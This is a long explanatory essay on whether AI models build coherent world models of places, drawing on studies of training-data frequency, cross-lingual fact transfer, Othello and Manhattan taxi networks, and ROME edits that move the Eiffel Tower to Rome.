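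A model can answer accurately without always using a shared formula. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training text only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after a few examples in the prompt. Edits based on a shared formula worked only 44% of the time, so the model must have answered many of these questions in some other way, possibly from separate associations. It could do the same for obscure towers, so naming the right country is weak evidence that the model treats all landmarks alike.

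A shared formula isn't necessarily a map either. It could link landmarks to country names without representing where any of the countries are.

### Fame in pictures

Frequency matters for images too. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five collections of captioned pictures. They counted a picture only if its caption contained the concept and a separate image-tagging model detected it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

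Performance rose by about the same amount each time the number of pictures increased tenfold, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures helped about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. To check whether near-copies of the test pictures explained the trend, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a collection of 200 million. Performance changed a lot, but the trend remained.

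The trend probably comes from incomplete training, because rare captions give the encoder fewer chances to adjust. With ideal contrastive training, a caption's score would reflect PMI and so wouldn't depend on how common the caption is. Most of the concepts were kinds of things, such as birds, cars and dishes, so the study provides little direct evidence about individual landmarks.

In a later study, *Beyond Memorization*, Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 55,546 photographs of buildings from 157 countries and asked over 30 models when each building was completed. They measured a building's fame by its Wikipedia page views over a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer was within five years of the right date for 24% of buildings with fewer than 100 views and for 58% of those with more than 100,000.

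Networks trained only to date buildings from photographs did no better on famous buildings, as they might have if those buildings were easier to date from their style. ResNet-50, for example, scored 12% on the least viewed buildings and 9% on the most viewed. That drop could be chance, since the published percentages fit a group of only 113 highly viewed buildings in the test, but Gemini's gain of 34 points is far too large to be explained that way.

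The most likely explanation is that Gemini recognised the famous buildings and recalled their dates. Szu-Tu and colleagues treat this as memorisation rather than architectural understanding. But an expert in architecture would also use the date of a building they recognised. Gemini also did better than ResNet-50 on the least viewed buildings, though it may have learned from their Wikipedia pages.

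Fame doesn't always have such a large effect. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) finds only weak correlations between an attraction's page views and how faithfully Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, depicts it. This is hard to reconcile with a steady gain for every tenfold increase in training pictures, unless page views are a poor guide to how many of those pictures exist. They may well be, since tourists can photograph a place constantly without looking it up.

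### Finding the texts behind an answer

When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that matches an answer word for word against the 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, that an OLMo model learned from. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so it can find the longest match for any phrase without reading the whole collection. It keeps the matches made up of the rarest tokens and shows up to ten documents for each, all within about 4.5 seconds.

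When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, Liu and colleagues' tool found the same words in the model's training text. They warn that such a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The reply "the Eiffel Tower" would match an enormous number of documents, but those matches wouldn't explain why the model chose that name for a particular drawing.

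The lack of a match is also poor evidence that the model worked something out. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank a code snippet's true source first after someone renamed its variables, because each new name interrupts the match. The problem appeared in passages longer than 15 tokens. It would be worse for a translation, since an English answer learned from an Indonesian article might share only the landmark's name with its source.

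Researchers could also start from a landmark and count how often it appears in the training text. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a comparison between the entities that appear most often in a model's training text and those that appear exactly once. Landmarks that appear only once would make a good test. Researchers could read the one document that names the landmark, then ask the model questions whose answers follow from the document but aren't stated in it.

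Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested language models on places that had no training descriptions. They further trained three models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles or London, taken from Airbnb listings, but withheld whole districts. A model that had learned that several places are a short walk from the beach might then correctly describe a place in the next district.

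Models that received coordinates as text were generally best at reproducing descriptions they had trained on. In the withheld districts, models did better if they received each location as a vector designed to reflect position continuously. Good recall of well-described places is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles the places between them. But the vectors gave the models part of the map in advance, so the improvement isn't evidence that they would have built a map from ordinary text.

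### A landmark described in one language

Suppose a tower in an Indonesian town appears in many Indonesian articles but hardly any English ones. A chatbot's ability to answer an English question about the tower depends on whether it can use facts learned in one language to answer in another.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tested whether models can answer in one language what they learned in another. They used 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One question is about the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, a fact well known in Germany and obscure elsewhere. The researchers machine-translated each question into the other 11 languages, and human annotators checked the translations and corrected any errors. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, answered correctly in both the original language and the translated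 one in 41.6% of cases. When it knew the answer in the original language, it also answered correctly in the translated language 65.0% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that it knew about 64% of the answers in their original language.

The alphabet made a large difference. Transfer from German to Indonesian was perfect, while transfer from Portuguese to Japanese was 23.5%. Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but it uses the same alphabet, and facts transferred between it and those languages about as well as they did among the European languages. A chatbot asked about the Indonesian tower in English would therefore have a fair chance of answering correctly, but would probably do worse if asked in Japanese.

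Models sometimes seem to fail because they don't retrieve knowledge they have. Transfer for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 62.3% to 70.0% when the prompt named the original language, and to 75.8% when it gave the title of the original article. Similarly, a model could have learned a lot about the Indonesian tower without linking that knowledge to the tower's English name.

These scores may also overstate transfer. The absence of a Wikipedia article doesn't guarantee that a model never encountered the fact in that language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as what a fictional company sells, and adding them to the training text of new models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. The researchers then fitted the accuracy on questions in language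 A as

$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of appearances in the two languages. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of a text in the other language compared with one in the same language. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters. At that rate, it takes about 110 Arabic texts to match one English text. In a model with 7 billion parameters the ratio was 5.9%, or about 17 texts to one.

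To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with the same words but separate sets of tokens. Facts still didn't transfer between the copies. The two sets of word vectors were arranged similarly, and a linear formula could largely line them up, but matching words didn't have matching vectors. When the researchers forced each pair of matching words to share half of their vectors, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

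The result for the two copies is evidence against a single, language-independent model of the world, at least in networks of this size. It isn't evidence against maps, because a network could have an English map and an Arabic map with the same shape but no link between a place's name on one and its name on the other.

It also suggests why the alphabet matters. Indonesian writers call the Eiffel Tower "Menara Eiffel", so half of the name is the same as in English, while Japanese writers use different characters for the whole name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds in several languages, but the bridge is famous in all of them, so the model had many chances to connect its names. A landmark that people describe in only one language may well have no such feature.

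### Default answers

*Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026), a study by Zilong Liu and others, covers 297 kinds of place and finds that language models share strong defaults when asked to name an example. All 11 models in the study named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo, and eight usually named Paris when asked for a city, according to Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) in *Geography According to ChatGPT*.

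Frequency in the training text can't fully explain a model's default answer. The United States and France are among the most frequently mentioned countries in the OLMo 2 training text, but when Janowicz and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to name a country, GPT-4.1 answered "Brazil" 190 times out of 200 and GPT-5 mostly answered "Japan". Differences between OLMo 2's training text and OpenAI's are unlikely to explain this, because Kandpal and colleagues found that trivia facts had nearly the same frequency ranking in five separately collected bodies of text.

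The wording matters as well. GPT-5.1 answered "Japan" 168 times out of 200 to "Name a country, please", but "Canada" 104 times to "Please name a country". This looks like a drastic change, but it may come from a small one inside the model. Before the software turns the scores $s$ into probabilities, it divides them by a number called the temperature, $T$:

$$p(w) \propto e^{s_w/T}$$

The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which magnifies differences between scores. Every answer at this setting named one of the two countries, so we can estimate the gap between their scores. If one score per country decides the answer, Japan's score was $0.3 \times \ln(168/32) \approx 0.50$ higher than the other country's with the first wording and about 0.02 lower with the second. With the same scores at a temperature of 1, Japan would get 62% of the answers naming either country with the first wording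 and 49% with the second.

The question about countries has no right answer, so a slight bias toward one country decides the response. A clear photograph of the Eiffel Tower would probably outweigh any bias toward another name, but a rough sketch that fits three towers might not. In that case, even moving the word "please" could change the answer. A sketch test should therefore use several wordings of the prompt and report how often each name appears.

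A model's default answer can also be right by luck. In a comparison in *VILA* (2023), LLaVA-1.5 named the correct city for only two of four landmark photographs and tended to fall back on common cities such as Tokyo. Four photographs are too few to measure this tendency, but a model that often answers "Tokyo" would give the right city for Tokyo Tower without recognising the tower.

### Two towers with the same outline

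A matched comparison would use landmarks with the same outline but different levels of fame. One possible pair is Blackpool Tower and the Torre del Reformador, a steel tower in Guatemala City built in 1935 and modelled on the Eiffel Tower. A drawing of splayed legs and a tapering lattice could fit either one, especially if it left out the brick building around the base of Blackpool Tower. Most of the writing about the Guatemalan tower is probably in Spanish.

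If a drawing fits both towers equally well, naming the more famous one is a sensible guess and doesn't show that the chatbot can't recognise the other. Each drawing needs a detail that identifies its tower, such as the brick building for Blackpool or the road between the legs for Guatemala City. People who know both towers should first confirm that the two drawings are equally easy to identify.

Suppose a chatbot can name Blackpool Tower but not the Torre del Reformador. The clustering explanation predicts this, but famous landmarks appear in more photographs as well as more texts, so the vision encoder may have processed many more captioned pictures of Blackpool Tower.

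To separate the two causes, researchers need towers that are common in text but rare in photographs, and the reverse. The table gives invented results for four such groups.

| Group of towers | Named from a sketch | Country given, when told the name |
|---|---|---|
| Many texts, many photographs | 80% | 90% |
| Many texts, few photographs | 45% | 88% |
| Few texts, many photographs | 70% | 50% |
| Few texts, few photographs | 35% | 48% |

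Comparing only the first and last groups would show that fame adds 45 points to naming and 42 points to knowing the country, but not why. Comparing all four groups shows that photographs add 35 points to naming and texts only 10, while texts add 40 points to knowing the country and photographs only 2. In this made-up case, fame improves naming mostly through the encoder's training, and knowledge of the country mostly through the language model's training. The count of texts has to exclude captions, or the two causes will overlap again.

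Asking the same questions in Spanish would test whether the language of the question matters. If the chatbot gives the Guatemalan tower's height and date correctly in Spanish but not in English, it has learned the facts but can't retrieve them when asked in English. If it fails in both languages, it probably never learned them.

If the chatbot can't locate the Torre del Reformador, researchers could also tell it that the tower is in Guatemala City and then ask for the direction from there to other landmarks. A model with a usable map should now do about as well as it does for Blackpool Tower, even though the number of training texts about the Guatemalan tower hasn't changed. A model that depends on associations with the tower's name should still do worse, unless it can use associations with Guatemala City instead. To limit this, the questions should involve landmarks that rarely appear in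 texts with that city.

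## Whether knowledge of a landmark holds together

Naming a landmark is a weak test of a world model because a single association is enough to pass it. Mitchell describes such a shortcut in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A network seemed able to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but it was partly responding to rulers, which appeared more often in the pictures of malignant lesions.

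A stronger test asks many questions whose answers depend on one another. The coordinates of a set of landmarks fix every distance between them, so answers that come from one map can't vary independently. Even wrong answers can help show whether a model uses one map. If it places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon and uses that position for every answer, its directions from the tower to London, Rome and Berlin will all fit Lyon. Errors from separate associations would not fit any single place.

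The best questions are ones whose answers nobody has written down. Guidebooks mention that a visitor who faces the tower from the Pont d'Iéna has the Trocadéro behind them. It is less likely that any text says what is behind a visitor who faces it from the next bridge downstream, the Pont de Bir-Hakeim. From there, the tower is at a bearing of about 59° (measured clockwise from north) and the Maison de la Radio, a broadcasting headquarters, is at about 241°. The bearings differ by 182°, so the Maison de la Radio is almost directly behind the visitor.

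Shadows work in the same way. When the sun is due south, the tower's shadow points north, and a model could get this right from the general rule for noon shadows in Europe. But at twelve o'clock on a June day, the shadow points north-west, because Paris clocks run almost two hours ahead of the sun in summer. The midday shadow of the Sky Tower in Auckland points south.

Most of the detailed experiments on coherence use small networks trained on one game or one city, because researchers can then check every answer against a complete description of that game or city. These networks have learned no English, so researchers can use them to study what kind of structure next-token training produces, but not what a chatbot has learned about Paris.

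### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the input did not indicate that there was a board or which squares were neighbours.

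After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games that weren't in its training data.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

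They also tested whether the network used this information. They changed the activations until the probe's reading for one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the predictions left out a legal move or included an illegal one 0.12 times per board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised moves for those boards, so this is much better evidence of a usable model than a probe alone.

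The need for a nonlinear probe turned out to depend on how the researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the same network and found that a linear probe works if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Suppose $m$ is 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and $t$ is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then

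$$c = m\,t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can't compute their product, so a linear probe for black discs fails even if the network stores $m$ perfectly. A probe for latitude and longitude could miss a landmark's position in the same way if a language model stored it in other terms.

Later doubts are about how the network works out the board. Researchers who traced the calculation found many rules for particular squares instead of one general procedure. For example, if a disc has just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron applies this rule only to that part of the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

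This looks like the rules-of-thumb explanation, but a network of this kind may have few other ways to track the board. It completes the board only in its later layers, and the early layers can't use that result at the next move, so it has to rebuild the board from the list of moves each time. Local rules may be a practical way to do that, and the interventions suggest that the resulting board is good enough to determine the next move.

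In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment by training seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original experiment. The replication makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but all seven models still learned a small world with fixed rules.

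### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A program can sometimes predict legal moves in a game nearly every time without storing anything about the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

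They therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. Their distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different situations. They applied both tests to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes and a third from random walks.

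All three predicted a legal move almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. To test them with detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's choice with another legal move and let it continue from there. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid when each move had a 0%, 1%, 10% or 75% chance of being replaced at random.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 0% | 1% | 10% | 75% |
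|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The published experiment replaced some of the network's moves rather than closing streets. With 1% of moves replaced, the shortest-route network's accuracy was close to Vafa's figure, at 69% when the replacements were random and 66% when the researchers chose the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

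The shortest routes in the training data contained about 38 moves on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about 32% of trips of that length would include one ($1 - 0.99^{38}$). The share of valid routes fell by about 30 percentage points, so almost every trip with a detour must have failed, even though a driver with a map of Manhattan could recover from one wrong turn.

But the network trained on random walks did recover. Random walks cover the same streets in many different orders, including wrong turns that shortest routes never contain. In Othello, a network trained on random games likewise played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Writing about Paris is probably more like the championship games, because it repeats the same sights and walks. If so, a chatbot could do well on popular routes and badly just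 off them.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

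Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion for the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations whether the taxi was there. Given the current intersection and a legal move, they could also identify the next intersection in 89% of cases. To test whether the network used this map, they changed its activations as if the taxi had moved to another intersection beside its destination. The network then chose the right move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

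They attribute the illegal moves to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The activation patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can override it. This happened mostly when the taxi had already made many moves but was still far from its destination, which is rare in the training data. Strengthening the signal for the true intersection after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harsh version of the detour test, it raised the share of successful trips from 63% to 72%, so more than a quarter still failed.

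The other two networks did much worse on the same measures. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. So the network that failed after a single detour had a poor map, while the one that produced impossible streets had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. Likewise, a chatbot that gives the wrong direction from the Pont de Bir-Hakeim could have stored the wrong location for the bridge, or could have confused the bridge with another while working out the answer.

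The training method also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that including prediction of several tokens ahead in training improved compression on the shortest-route data but slightly lowered the network's precision in distinguishing different situations. Beckmann and colleagues found that a small network trained on random walks, and also trained to predict its own next internal state, had the clearest record of which streets connect. It also lost track of its position less often than the same-sized network without this additional training.

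### What a trained network assumes about a new task

A network with a general model of its world should also use that model for tasks it wasn't trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training networks further on small amounts of new data and examining how they generalised.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on a few examples. If the network generalised from boards, it should give the same label to two games that reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the type used in chatbots scored 0.70, and the same design without any Othello training scored 0.71. Learning to play had apparently not made the network more likely to treat identical boards alike.

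The trained networks also tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. We would expect this if next-token training teaches a network just enough about the world to predict the next token.

The random-walk taxi network similarly tended to have similar activations for intersections with the same legal moves, but it could still distinguish almost all of them. A network can therefore group situations by what can happen next and still have a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this grouping makes mistakes less harmful, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal moves will still make a legal move.

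The other main experiment used simulated planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance.

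Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. A light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the orbits contain hardly any information about that mass, which is part of the formula. But the force on a single planet varies in strength only with its distance from the sun, and the network's predictions for our own solar system were also poor. The network had learned to continue orbits but had not learned the law behind them, or at least not in a form it could apply to the new task.

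In a similar test, researchers could invent a word that applies only to landmarks north of a certain latitude, train a language model on a few examples without explaining the rule, and then ask whether the word applies to other landmarks. A model that relies on position should apply the word correctly, even to obscure landmarks. If it relies on countries or fame, it should make different mistakes.

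### Pulleys, seating plans and flight paths

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested chatbots with pulley systems. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. It depends on how the parts are connected, so counting them isn't enough. They presented each system as drawing code, with no picture, and added pulleys that redirected the rope without changing the mechanical advantage.

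GPT-4, its vision version, Claude 3 Opus and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave the right mechanical advantage for a pulley system, a whole number from 1 to 5, in 23% to 26% of trials. That is barely above the 20% expected from guessing within that range. Their estimates rose with the true value, which accounted for 42% of the variation in GPT-4o's estimates. But the number of pulleys predicted the estimates best, so the models seem mostly to have counted pulleys. They left out pulleys that weren't part of the system and mostly ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness.

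Two more studies tested whether the models took the connections into account. When one system worked and the other had its parts scattered at random, the models identified the working one with a score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. When both systems were connected but one transferred no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about chance level. The models may have succeeded in the first case only because scattered parts have less orderly coordinates. The equivalent for a sketched landmark would be recognizing that the strokes form a tower without working out which parts hold up the others.

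Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one possible arrangement. The compression test checked whether a model allowed the same further statements after two sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. Three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, so the puzzles weren't too complicated to keep track of.

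Models can show the same inconsistency when asked about real places. In 2023, a user asked GPT-4 whether the most direct flight from Ecuador to Sri Lanka would pass over various countries. Most of its short answers were right, including that the plane wouldn't cross Egypt. But its explanations described a route that crossed the Atlantic before reaching Brazil, then passed over southern Africa. The actual route leaves South America near its northern coast and crosses the southern Sahara and Yemen. One conversation is weak evidence about GPT-4 in general, but it illustrates how a model can answer correctly without a consistent map.

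Current chatbots are much newer than these models and may well do better. GPT-4o, the newest model in the pulley study, was the most accurate, though only by 2.4 percentage points. Many newer models can also work out directions in a reasoning trace, so a test should include a condition in which the model has to answer immediately.

A test of directions should also score consistency separately from accuracy. If a model answers that Notre-Dame is east of the Eiffel Tower, it should also answer that the tower is west of Notre-Dame. A model with a mirror-image map of Paris would pass this check and give the right distances but get east and west wrong. A model that used unrelated associations might get many answers right and still contradict itself when asked the reverse question.

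### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can also test coherence by changing one fact inside a model and checking which other facts change with it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The researchers first looked for the part of the network that retrieves the tower's location. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", scrambled the activations for the tower's name, and restored them a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back "Paris". The small networks in the middle layers had the largest effect while the model was processing the name.

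ROME treats a table of weights $W$ in one of these layers as a store of facts. The activations for "Eiffel Tower" act as a key $k_*$, and multiplying the key by the table gives a vector $Wk_*$ that carries information about the tower. The researchers calculate a new vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", then change the table to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k_*}$$

where $u$ is a version of the key adjusted to disturb other stored facts as little as possible. Multiplying the new table by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by the fraction $u^\top k / u^\top k_*$ of that amount. If this fraction is 0.1 for some other phrase, for example, the phrase gets only a tenth of the change.

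Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does affect some related facts. According to the forum post *But is it really in Rome?*, the edited model wrote that the tower is across from St Peter's Basilica, so it had combined the new city with a landmark there. But in other tests the post reports, mostly on the older model GPT-2, the change depended on the words "Eiffel Tower". The model wrote about the Colosseum when a prompt about Rome didn't mention the tower, and it still placed the tower in Paris when the prompt was about Paris.

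The same thing happened with people. After the model was edited to give English as the French actress Danielle Darrieux's first language, it answered "English" when the prompt named her but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

Edits also affected facts that should have stayed the same. An edit to what cheese is made from had no effect on the French word "fromage", but it sometimes changed the answers for cheddar, feta and gouda. Another edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, and the model then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". These models therefore fail the fifth condition for a world model, because edits miss some facts they should change and alter others they should not.

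One interpretation is that the model stored "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" separately from "the famous tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower", so changing one did not change the other. If both had depended on a single record of the tower's location, editing that record should have changed both.

The formula suggests another explanation. ROME changes what one table returns for one key, and the words "the famous tower in Paris" produce a different key. Even a model with an excellent map would give inconsistent answers if someone changed the result of one look-up but not the map. The post compares this to brain surgery that changes one of a person's beliefs, and we would not expect the person's other beliefs to adjust immediately.

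The editing tool caused some of the damage. Certain single edits had made models break down completely, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to irregularities in the code that implemented the method. Their corrected version avoided the breakdowns even after many edits. This doesn't settle whether editing one fact should also change related facts, but it is a reason not to attribute every failure to the model's knowledge.

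*Long-form evaluation of model editing* finds that the usual scores for edits, which come from short prompts, have very little relationship to how well an edit works in longer text. An edited model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome" may still write that the tower is in Paris a few paragraphs later.

The right answers aren't always clear, either. If the tower is now in Rome, Gustave Eiffel may have built it there, or someone may have moved it there later. In the first case the Champ de Mars never had a tower, and in the second it has an empty space. A commenter on the post similarly argues that editing a model's understanding is an underspecified task even with perfect tools.

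Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the same change in the prompt, telling an unedited model that engineers moved the tower to Rome in 2020. They could then ask which river is nearest, which language the ticket office uses and what visitors to the Champ de Mars now find. If the model answers correctly here but not after an edit, the edit probably caused the errors. If it fails both times, the problem is more likely in how the model connects its facts.

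### People's mental maps

Defenders of language models can reply that people's knowledge of places is also patchy. Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, California, but people often assume the opposite because most of Nevada is east of California. Many would also be surprised that the Colosseum is farther north than the Empire State Building. Someone can name and describe all these places correctly and still be wrong about their relative positions.

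The mistake about Reno suggests that people place a city partly by remembering which state it is in and where that state is. Barenholtz found something similar in Llama-2, whose activations were much better at placing countries than at ordering places within them. A map that is accurate for countries but poor within them doesn't necessarily mean that a model has only word statistics.

People's maps of familiar countries can also be quite inaccurate. Louwerse and Zwaan's students drew maps of American cities, and even the average of those maps was only roughly right. A typical student probably did worse, because averaging cancels some individual errors.

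The taxi test was also harder than it sounds, because the networks had to work out the taxi's position from a list of moves, with no street signs. A driver who knows Manhattan well might get lost after 60 turns while blindfolded, but that would not show that the driver had no mental map of the city.

This reply is a good reason not to require perfect consistency of a world model, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's errors have the same cause as a person's. Someone who places Reno east of San Diego usually makes a systematic mistake, and one look at an atlas can correct their answers to many later questions. Researchers could ask people and chatbots the same questions about real landmarks, point out one error to each, and then ask questions that depend on the corrected fact. For example, if both had misplaced the Maison de la Radio, they should change their answers about what is behind a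 viewer on the Pont de Bir-Hakeim, but not their answers about the Trocadéro.
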